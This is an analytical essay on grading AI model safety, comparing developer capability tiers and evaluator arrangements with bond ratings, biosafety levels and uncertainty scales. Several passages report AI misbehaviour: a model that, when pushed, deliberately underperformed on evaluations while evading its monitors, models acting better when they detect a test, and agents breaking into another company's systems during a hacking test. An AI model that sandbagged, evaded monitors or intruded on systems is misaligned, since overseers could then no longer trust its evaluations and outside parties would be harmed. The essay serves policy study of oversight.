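A rule can make crossing one boundary matter far more than crossing the others. Suppose an ordinary one-notch downgrade adds 0.2 percentage points to a company's borrowing costs, but a downgrade from BBB- to BB+, which takes the company out of investment grade, adds a full point because many funds must then sell its bonds. On $1 billion of debt, the ordinary downgrade costs $2 million a year and the loss of investment grade costs $10 million. The company will try much harder to avoid the second, by repaying debt or by making its accounts look better to the agency.

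Löffler explains why some buyers don't complain when a rating is too generous. A fund manager who is allowed to hold only highly rated bonds can earn more by buying risky bonds with inflated ratings, and still obey the rule. The rule is meant to restrain the manager, but it gives both the seller and the manager a reason to want a generous rating.

The seller usually pays for the letter too. Structured finance supplied an average of 32.2 percent of Moody's revenue from 1998 to 2010, and from 2005 to 2007 it brought in more than the traditional rating business. Concern for its reputation should have restrained the agency, and Löffler tested this with Moody's share price. The price fell by an average of 0.41 percent when Moody's reversed a rating change it had made in the previous three months, but it didn't consistently fall when highly rated borrowers defaulted. Reversing a rating seems to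 have hurt the share price more reliably than getting one wrong, which would discourage the agency from correcting mistakes.

In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform after the financial crisis, directed the SEC to remove requirements for ratings from its rules. One argument for this was that issuers or investors would pay for ratings anyway if the information was valuable. *De-regulating Markets for Financial Information* (Kurlat and Veldkamp, 2011) points out that they may not. Investors can learn part of what a rating contains from the bond's price, so each may wait for someone else to pay. Issuers may also decline to pay if they expect investors to buy the ratings themselves.

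Lawmakers would face the same dilemma with AI. If a hospital regulator required a B, developers would have reason to aim for the bottom of the B tier, and hospitals could comply by buying the cheapest B-rated model. Without such a rule, too few people might pay for testing. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring a fully published evaluation instead of a particular grade.

### Documented in AI: who controls publication

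Developers' control over what evaluators may see and publish is the best-documented AI parallel so far, because both sides have described their terms. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The company said evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the developer they assess. It also said it couldn't publish all its safety evidence, because some would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted that the company can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

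The first major result came in November, after METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models, and that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The public can't judge whether all the redactions were justified.

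METR thought earlier assessments had left out less of the important information. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it had access to five passages missing from the public version and tried to mark where private evidence had influenced its conclusions. If METR had issued letter grades, a B would not have shown whether readers could check almost all the important evidence or very little of it.

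OpenAI's terms are more restrictive in some respects. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named four assessors: METR; the safety lab Apollo Research; Transluce, which studies AI behaviour; and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

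*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This right is valuable because readers can then learn that something is missing, even when they can't see what.

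Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, had promised employee-level access. Many safety researchers think the company's new AI safety programme falls far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agrees but still welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it.

In one documented case, a boundary also hid a close result. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, which readers of the public version couldn't have distinguished from 1.2. It suggested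 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's statement matched its central estimate, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, and nothing here shows that it adjusted the number to stay below two.

### Still mostly predicted: tuning and selective publication

The evidence that developers tune their models to known safety tests is much weaker. METR's November assessment contains a hint that they may tune to benchmarks in general. Anthropic's scores on a broad capability index had been growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or that other developers may tune theirs to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. METR's figures don't establish the second explanation,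 and the index measures capability rather than safety.

Still, developers have an opportunity to fix only the failures a test found. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published principles for outside assessors in September 2026 that included time to fix problems before publication. This is sensible, since publishing an unrepaired flaw could help attackers. But suppose an evaluator finds 60 failures in 1,000 prompts and the developer blocks only those 60 requests. The violation rate on the same test will fall to zero, while new prompts of the same kind may still produce failures close to 6 percent of the time. The evaluator has to retest with new prompts to find out whether the developer fixed the underlying problem. MLCommons keeps its official prompts confidential, which makes this kind of tuning harder.

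Developers can also improve a grade without changing the model, by choosing which results to publish. Suppose a model's true violation rate is 3.2 percent and a B requires 3 percent or less. The model will get a B on about 40 percent of tests with 1,000 independent responses. If the developer runs five such tests with new prompts and publishes only the best result, the chance of a B rises to about 92 percent. The published grade would be misleading even if each result were honest. Requiring developers to register every test before running it and to publish all the results would remove this advantage.

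In the closest documented case, some companies kept their systems off the French AILuminate list. A company might do this because it objects to the test's design or refuses all benchmarking as a matter of policy, so it would be hasty to assume poor results, as the public does in Harbaugh and Rasmusen's model.

If developers start building models to reach a boundary, exact rates should reveal it. Suppose 30 models score between 2.8 and 3 percent and only 8 score between 3 and 3.2 percent. If models were equally likely to fall on either side of 3 percent, a split this uneven would happen less than one time in a thousand. Such a split would suggest that developers had tuned their models or picked their results, though some might have made real improvements to reach the boundary. Outsiders can check this only if the grader publishes the rates along with the letters.

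## Capability tiers that trigger safeguards

Companies that build frontier models also assign those models to tiers. Unlike an outsider's letter grade, which informs someone else's choice, these tiers bind the company that assigns them. The developer has promised stronger safeguards once a model reaches a given level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. It therefore bears the burden of any safeguards its own decision triggers, and it often has to make that decision before anyone knows whether the model has the ability.

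### Three developers' frameworks

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two tiers, High for capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical for those that could open unprecedented ones. The company judges biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement separately, so a model can be Critical in one area and below High in another. It also studies some risks without assigning them tiers, including long-range autonomy and nuclear and radiological risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025).

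Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 17, 2026), they mark the point where a model could pose a severe risk unless the company adds protections. When the Future of Life Institute reviewed the framework in late 2025, the levels covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research, with exploratory work on misalignment. Google chose these areas based on what it called "early research".

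| Threshold | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: High in biology and chemistry | Secure the model against theft; add safeguards against misuse before release |
| OpenAI: High in cybersecurity | The same, and probably add safeguards against the model's own misconduct in large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI: High in AI self-improvement | Secure the model against theft |
| OpenAI: Critical in any area | Have safeguards in place during development too, even if it plans no release |
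| Google DeepMind: a Critical Capability Level | Raise security, and review a written argument that the risk is acceptable before general release |
| Anthropic: thresholds for weapons and AI research | Assess the risk in public reports and set public goals for safeguards |

The Critical row comes from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and the three High rows come from a forum summary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. According to the summary, OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to the Critical thresholds. Google DeepMind's framework names general levels of security without fixing the measures for each, because the company expects those measures "to evolve substantially" (quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment*, 2025).

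### What Anthropic's third version changed

Anthropic's original scheme was the closest to a rating scale. Its numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, each came with security and deployment standards. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that applied to its 2025 models, the company could deploy a model with the ASL-2 standard if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise, it had to apply the ASL-3 safeguards and run a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model did not need stronger ones.

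Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy tied each capability level to the protections needed to keep risk acceptable, and committed Anthropic to pausing development if it couldn't provide them. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite that took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. It separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's policy page (2026) describes two new kinds of document: Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports, which quantify the risk across all its deployed models.

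Three smaller updates followed. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company can pause whenever it chooses, which is much weaker than a promise to pause. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, request outside review of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

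Version 3.1 also clarified the threshold for AI research, which a model crosses if it doubles the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities. Doubling the productivity of Anthropic's researchers isn't necessarily enough. The company's August statement that AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2" uses the same multiple, which helps explain why outsiders cared how close the private estimate was to two.

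AI News' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports* relays Anthropic's view that two years under the old policy had made it less sure how to tell when a model crosses a threshold, which was one reason for the rewrite. A fixed response works well only if someone can tell that a model has crossed the threshold. In a Risk Report, the company can describe a doubtful case at length, but outsiders have less to hold it to.

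In a May 2026 post about new legal requirements, OpenAI called its Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). By August, it was planning to revise the framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* grouped the company's safeguards by stage: containment during research, alignment tests and monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

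### When a developer cannot rule the ability out

A capability test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, so a low score doesn't prove that the model is below a threshold. Developers can either wait for proof that a model is dangerous or treat it as dangerous until they have proof that it isn't. Anthropic's phrase "sufficiently far away" called for proof that a model isn't dangerous, and both Anthropic and OpenAI took this approach in 2025.

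Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025. The relevant threshold was whether the model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic did not conclude that Opus 4 had crossed this threshold, but said it could not clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model.

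The main evidence in the Opus 4 system card came from a trial in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Plans written with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those written with the internet alone. Anthropic had estimated beforehand that a multiple of 5 would mean significant additional risk and that 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable.

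Opus 4 scored 2.53, below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, but Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway. Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, scored 1.70 and stayed at ASL-2. The models were treated differently because Anthropic was less comfortable with Opus 4's margin, though a reader who knew only the two levels would naturally assume that the threshold lay between them. Anthropic's judgement seems defensible, since a model that scored 2.53 could easily have scored above 2.8 in a second trial.

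The safeguards targeted these weapons narrowly. In 2024 Anthropic had planned four layers: access controls, classifiers that check prompts and answers in real time, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. The security standard was meant to protect the model's weights from theft. It had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but eight days before the release, Anthropic amended the policy so that the standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. "ASL-3" therefore required slightly less when Anthropic first used it than it had two weeks earlier.

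On July 17, 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code over long tasks. OpenAI treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry, the tier for systems that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this and was acting as a precaution. OpenAI's tests included written questions about the stages of an attack, virology troubleshooting and laboratory protocols.

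None of those tests put a novice in a laboratory, so even excellent scores could not have shown whether a model met the threshold. Anthropic's trial came closer because it measured what people did with the model, though they only wrote plans. OpenAI put in place refusal training, constant monitoring by classifiers, and enforcement against accounts that broke the rules. It had prepared for this in June, when it announced that its models were approaching the threshold. GPT-5 followed in August, also as a High model, with what the Future of Life Institute describes as several layers of mitigation.

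**GPT-6 Astra.** The newest comparable decision concerns cybersecurity and a higher tier. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests. A model is Critical in this area if it meets either of two conditions:

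1. It can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
2. It can devise and carry out a novel cyberattack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, strengthened the model's encryption and isolation, and began monitoring every use of it as an agent. Twenty-five days after the first announcement, on September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) replaced "cannot rule out" with a finding that the model met the threshold.

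The evidence was much more direct than in the biology cases. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. The model might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI assembled 20 more recent ones from V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. While working on them, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In sessions led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

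A working attack proves that a model can carry one out, so OpenAI could resolve its doubt in under a month. Biologists can't responsibly run the equivalent experiment. OpenAI still had to use judgement in deciding that its evidence was enough, because the first condition refers to "many" critical systems and the examples it gave were mostly one browser engine, one browser and one operating system.

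Astra went on sale two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the protections and reports that when testers pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being caught. OpenAI has mostly seen this behavior when it asked for it. The finding will make later decisions harder, because if a model ever did this unasked, a low score would be very weak evidence that the model was below a threshold.

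Developers can also meet some of a threshold's requirements when they are unsure whether a model has crossed it. Under its old policy, Anthropic had to write a case about the risks of misaligned models once a model crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, which did some of the work that crossing the threshold would have required.

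Google sets alert thresholds below its Critical Capability Levels, and a model that reaches one gets more frequent testing and faster work on protections. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, although Google judged that it had not reached the Critical Capability Level. These alert thresholds are the closest thing in the three frameworks to a credit agency's outlook, because reaching one signals that a model's tier may soon change.

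### The cut-off

Decision theory has a standard rule for how likely it must be that a model is over the threshold before a developer should act as if it were. Let p be the probability that the model is over the threshold, c the loss from applying the stronger safeguards to a model that didn't need them, and m the loss from failing to apply them to one that did.

expected cost of applying them = (1 − p) × c

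expected cost of not applying them = p × m

The developer should apply them when the second is larger. Rearranging p × m > (1 − p) × c gives

p > c ÷ (c + m)

If a miss costs 20 times as much as needless safeguards, the cut-off is 1 ÷ 21, or about 4.8 percent.

| Cost of a miss, as a multiple of needless safeguards | Cut-off |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 16.7% |
| 20 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

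The developer did not publish a probability or a cost ratio in any of the three cases, so nobody outside knows which row it was in. "Cannot rule out" doesn't specify a probability either. Taken literally, it would cover any probability above zero, which would put almost every capable model in the top tier. Developers must therefore be using some cut-off in practice, whether or not they have written it down.

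Part of c is now public. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Astra was only part of the reason for the pause. In a separate incident, OpenAI's agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop customers' legitimate work, including defensive security.

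The other cost, m, is far harder to estimate, and it depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose a developer spends $500 million a year running a model. Monitoring adds $100 million and false alarms lose it another $50 million in business, so c is $150 million. If a miss would cost the world $3 billion, the cut-off is 4.8 percent. But if the developer would bear only $300 million of that, its private cut-off is 150 ÷ 450, or 33 percent. At a probability of 10 percent, the safeguards would be worthwhile for the public but not for a developer that counts only its own losses. Reputation and fear of regulation presumably narrow this gap, though nobody has measured by how much.

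The rule also assumes that the safeguards work. Strictly, m is the harm they would prevent minus their cost. If a model over the threshold would do harm worth 21 times c and the safeguards prevent all of it, m is 20 times c and the cut-off is 4.8 percent. If they prevent only half the harm, m falls to 9.5 times c and the cut-off rises to 9.5 percent. The calculation omits a third option, holding the model back until the safeguards improve, which OpenAI did to some extent with Astra. The higher cut-off is therefore not a reason for a developer with poor safeguards to leave them off.

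### Two models in the same tier

A tier assigned in this way depends on both the evidence about a model and how bad each kind of mistake would be. If the cut-off is a 4.8 percent chance of being over the threshold, a model with a 6 percent chance gets the same tier as one with a 99 percent chance. The first may well be harmless, while testers have more or less watched the second do the dangerous thing. If a tier held five models of each kind, only about five of the ten would be over the threshold.

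Identical models can also end up in different tiers. Suppose two developers have identical models, each with a 6 percent chance of being over the capability threshold. One developer considers failing to safeguard a model that is over the threshold 20 times as bad as applying needless safeguards, so its cut-off is 4.8 percent and it puts its model in the higher tier. The other considers it 10 times as bad, so its cut-off is 9.1 percent and it leaves its model in the lower tier. A reader comparing the published tiers would conclude that the second model is less capable, but the tiers differ only because its developer was less cautious.

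A model's tier can change because safeguards get cheaper, even if its capabilities stay the same. If c halves, the cut-off falls from 4.8 to 2.4 percent, so a developer should now move a model with a 4 percent chance of being over the capability threshold to the higher tier.

Even if it were certain which models had crossed the threshold, models within a tier would still differ, because High covers everything from its threshold up to Critical. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol was still High that summer. OpenAI strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch in between, so it evidently didn't think one set of safeguards suited every High model.

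### Does a tier for action need to describe ability?

A good reply to these objections is that a capability tier determines which protections the staff switch on, and was never a measurement. Similarly, a county may evacuate a street when a river is rising without predicting that every house will flood, and the order isn't false if some houses stay dry. A tier used this way should take into account how harmful a mistake would be. If it reflected only the model's most likely ability, a model with a 6 percent chance of being able to help make a nerve agent would get no protections.

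The reply holds for the developer's own staff, who have the full results and need an instruction, and for a customer who only wants to know whether the safeguards are on. Other people, however, read the tier as a measurement, partly because "High capability" sounds like a description of what a model can do. OpenAI was careful to say that it was *treating* ChatGPT agent as High, but a newspaper or a rival can easily drop that word when repeating the label.

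An insurer setting a premium, or an official deciding how urgently to patch the power grid, faces different consequences from a mistake than the developer does, and so needs a different cut-off. Neither can work out the probability from the tier without knowing how heavily the developer weighs a missed danger against unnecessary safeguards. A tier that triggers safeguards is also hard to check afterwards. If a model rated High as a precaution turns out to be harmless, the decision may still have been correct, because at a 4.8 percent cut-off about 20 in 21 of the models that only just qualify should be harmless. A developer that was too cautious, or that used the label to advertise its model's power, could defend its rating with the same arithmetic.

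### A common American hazard scale

A proposal from November 2026 would take the choice of tiers away from the companies. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a short policy paper that names no author, says that AI has no "common measuring stick" and that a handful of developers write their own rules. It calls for a single scale of hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards at each level. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the scale together, test it against real incidents and publish it within six months.

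The paper also proposes placing federal examiners inside the leading AI companies, with full access to models and facilities, to check whether safeguards match each model's risk. Its third part would hold military AI to standards like those for weapons and penalize companies that knowingly conceal serious risks.

It takes the scale from two existing schemes. The Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities into hazard categories according to how far the consequences of an accident could reach: beyond the site, across the site, or only the immediate area. Assessors make the first classification from the amount of radioactive material present, ignoring the safeguards, and they add up different materials:

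sum of (amount held ÷ threshold amount) ≥ 1

A building with 60 percent of the threshold amount of one material and 50 percent of another scores 1.1, so it moves into the higher category even though it is below the threshold for each. The AI developers judge each area separately, so a model just short of the thresholds in both biology and cybersecurity does not trigger the higher safeguards for either. It is an open question whether those dangers add up the way radioactive materials do, but anyone designing a common scale would have to answer it.

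The bigger difference is that inspectors can weigh plutonium, and the amount in a building doesn't depend on the inspector's skill. A hazard level for an AI model would rest on tests whose results can rise with the tester's skill, and the model can behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

Biosafety levels are a closer match for capability tiers. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention defines four, ranging from open-bench work in a teaching laboratory to sealed rooms where staff wear pressurised suits. The levels describe the laboratory and its working practices, while a separate scheme of risk groups classifies the organisms. The two numbers can differ because the same virus can need stricter containment for some procedures than for others. Biologists have therefore long used biosafety levels to set precautions rather than to classify the organism.

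They also have a written rule for uncertain cases. If a new organism is closely related to one that requires the highest level, laboratories must handle it at that level until they have enough data to confirm or change the level. The developers improvised much the same policy for Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Astra. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* has no rule for uncertain cases, and it doesn't specify how many levels there would be or how much evidence would put a model in one.

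A government scale would at least apply one cost ratio to every developer, and the agencies could count the public's losses as well as the developer's. Two identical models with a 6 percent chance of being over a threshold would then get the same level. The level would still mix evidence with costs, so a model with a 6 percent chance and one with a 99 percent chance could still share it. Six months is also a long wait, because if the length of task that AI agents can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will have roughly tripled by the time the agencies publish.

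## Reporting the grade and the uncertainty separately

A grader could publish a model's tier with a second symbol beside it to show how much doubt remains. Two models that need the same safeguards could then carry different labels. Bond raters, climate scientists and medical researchers have all built systems of this kind, and psychologists have tested how people read some of them.

### Moody's V Scores

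In February 2008, during the mortgage crisis, Moody's asked for comments on its ratings of structured finance. It received more than 200 replies, according to Investment Executive. Respondents overwhelmingly rejected a separate rating scale for these securities, but asked how certain Moody's was of the assumptions behind its ratings. Moody's kept the letter grades and added two measures for new deals. In *Statement of Raymond W. McDaniel* (2009), Moody's chief executive told the SEC that investors were asking two different questions: how uncertain the assumptions were, and how far a rating would move if the main ones changed.

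The V Score rates uncertainty from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each deal gets one score, which its safest and riskiest tranches share. *Assessing Analytic Uncertainties*, a 2009 article in Asset Securitization Report from inside Moody's, describes the calculation. Analysts score the historical data, the disclosure, and the deal's complexity and governance. Each of these four components has three or four parts and takes the worst score among them. The V Score is the simple average of the four component scores.

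Moody's used the worst part so that a single weakness would count, but averaging then dilutes it. A deal that scored 5 for its data and 1 for everything else would get (5 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 2.0, the same score Moody's gave to American prime car loans, which have one of the longest records in the industry.

A long record didn't guarantee a good score. American credit cards got 2.75, partly because their data covered no recession as severe as the one then under way. Japanese car loans scored 1 for data because theirs covered a long recession. An AI model that has answered a million casual users without trouble is like the American credit cards in having plenty of data but none from a hard test.

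Parameter sensitivities answer the second question by showing how many notches a rating moves when Moody's changes the inputs to its model. Asset Securitization Report's *Moody's Publishes Report on CLO Supplemental Risk Measures* gives an example for securities backed by company loans. Moody's assumes that 25 percent of the loans default and that lenders recover 45 percent of what they are owed, then changes these to 33 and 40 percent. Expected losses on the pool rise from 25% × 55% = 13.75 percent to 33% × 60% = 19.8 percent, and the top rating might fall three notches, from Aaa to Aa3. An AI grader could similarly report that a model's A would become a C if better elicitation doubled its hacking score.

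The 2008 replies are evidence that investors wanted such measures, but not that they used them. In 2009, Moody's was still asking how to validate the scores and whether a security with a high V Score should be eligible for an Aaa rating.

American law now requires something similar for all bond ratings. Under the SEC rule in eCFR's *Disclosure requirements*, an agency that takes a rating action must publish a form with separate items for the quality of its data, the rating's potential volatility, and the five assumptions that would matter most if they were wrong. The form must also give an expected probability of default, which agencies decline to attach to their letters. But the form is a separate document, so anyone who reads only the letter and outlook will miss it. For example, an October announcement from Moody's (2025) states the outlook and refers readers elsewhere for the sensitivity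 to assumptions.

### The climate panel's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, reports the probability of an outcome, which it calls likelihood, separately from the quality of the evidence. Its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gives each likelihood term a fixed meaning.

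| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The other scale, confidence, has five levels from very low to very high. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then use both ratings to choose a level, without a formula. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading confidence as a probability. They also tell authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they don't know.

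Under the guidance, authors who know the direction of an effect but not its size state their confidence and give no probability. AI evaluators are often in this position, because weak elicitation makes a capability score too low by an unknown amount. Authors who can justify a probability should have high confidence in it. If they have enough information, they should preferably give a full distribution instead of a word from the table. The distribution should include the tails, because an improbable outcome can still do enormous damage.

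The panel adopted common guidance partly because its teams had expressed uncertainty in different ways. In the previous report, one working group mostly used likelihood, while another combined likelihood with confidence, according to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010). Separate teams grading cyber and biological hazards could easily develop similar differences.

### Certainty of evidence in medicine

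Many medical guidelines use a system called GRADE. For each outcome, such as deaths or strokes, they give the size of a treatment's effect and a separate rating of high, moderate, low or very low for the certainty of the evidence. A drug can therefore have a large estimated benefit with low certainty.

The kind of study determines the starting rating. In the Australian government's guidance, NHMRC's *Assessing certainty of evidence*, trials start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower or raise the rating for stated reasons. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* lists five reasons for doubt, all of which have close equivalents in AI evaluation.

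| Reason for doubt in GRADE | A similar problem in an AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | The model behaves better because it recognises the test |
| Imprecision | The test has too few independent items |
| Inconsistency | Teams using different methods get different scores |
| Indirectness | The test is a poor stand-in for the real danger |
| Publication bias | The developer publishes only its best results |

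Reviewers who want one rating for all the evidence usually take the lowest certainty among the outcomes critical to the decision, as BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* explains. This avoids the V Score's averaging problem but could create another for AI, since almost every model has some critical hazard that nobody has tested well. If every model were rated "very low", the rating wouldn't help buyers choose between them.

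*GRADE guidelines 1* (2014) says that the system makes judgements transparent but can't eliminate them. But a reader who sees that reviewers lowered a rating for indirectness can disagree with that step and accept the rest of the assessment. Medical bodies in several countries have adopted GRADE, so specialists can evidently apply it, though adoption doesn't show that patients understand the ratings.

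An AI grader would need to choose its symbols carefully. The Japanese Society for Dialysis Therapy's *Peritoneal Dialysis Guidelines 2019 Part 2* labels certainty A, B, C or D. Those letters could confuse readers if they appeared next to a safety grade, because "A, D" would mean that a model looked very safe on almost no evidence. The guideline also defines D too strongly, as a belief that the true effect differs greatly from the estimate, when very weak evidence means that nobody knows how far off the estimate is.

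### How people read ranges and words

Organisations often fear that admitting doubt will make people trust them less. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested whether it does in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, participants read a short text containing a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some saw only the estimate of 1,484,000, while others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

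The table pools results from the four experiments and compares each format with the figure alone. Effects are in standard deviations, so 0.5 means the average answer moved by half the typical spread between readers.

| | Numerical range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty of the figure | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in its source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

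Showing the range reduced trust very little. Some reduction is also appropriate, because people who thought a figure was exact should trust it less once they learn that it isn't.

The second experiment is less encouraging for graders, because changing the width of the range had no significant effect on how uncertain people thought the figure was. Van der Bles and colleagues halved the width for some readers and doubled it for others. Readers noticed the range but largely missed how wide it was. They may have had nothing to compare it with, so a grader could print the typical width for similar models next to it. In the third experiment, adding only the word "estimated" didn't make the figure seem any less certain.

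The BBC then let the researchers vary a live news article reporting unemployment of 3.9 percent. Among the 1,531 readers who answered questions, those who saw the range of 3.7 to 4.1 percent thought the figure was slightly more uncertain (an effect of 0.19), but their trust in the figure and in the statisticians did not change significantly.

Other results are mixed. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes a study in which people expressed less trust in scientists when a forecast of COVID-19 deaths was a range instead of a single number. In research reviewed in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, between 25 and 49 percent of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8 and 20 percent took them as a sign of the opposite. These studies measured attitudes, so they don't show whether a hospital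 manager who trusts an interval would choose the right model.

Words convey probability less accurately than numbers. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that people's interpretations of the climate panel's probability terms poorly matched the panel's table of definitions, and that showing them the table helped only slightly. People read terms for high probabilities as lower than intended and terms for low probabilities as higher, and some put the terms in the wrong order. Organisations also define the same words differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* shows that "very likely" means 90 to 100 percent for the climate panel but 90 to 95 percent for the food authority.

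*On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes an experiment in which 1,202 people read a fictional intelligence assessment. Their understanding matched the official scale significantly better when they saw numerical ranges, with or without probability words, than when they saw the words alone.

### One model in four formats

Suppose a grader uses five tiers, with 5 the most dangerous, and thinks a model has a 60 percent chance of being in tier 3, a 30 percent chance of tier 4 and a 10 percent chance of tier 5.

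If the grader publishes only the most probable tier, the grade is 3. A more cautious grader might choose the lowest tier that leaves at most a 10 percent chance of a worse tier, which is 4. With a 5 percent limit, the grade would be 5. Buyers therefore need to know how the grader chose the grade as well as the grade itself.

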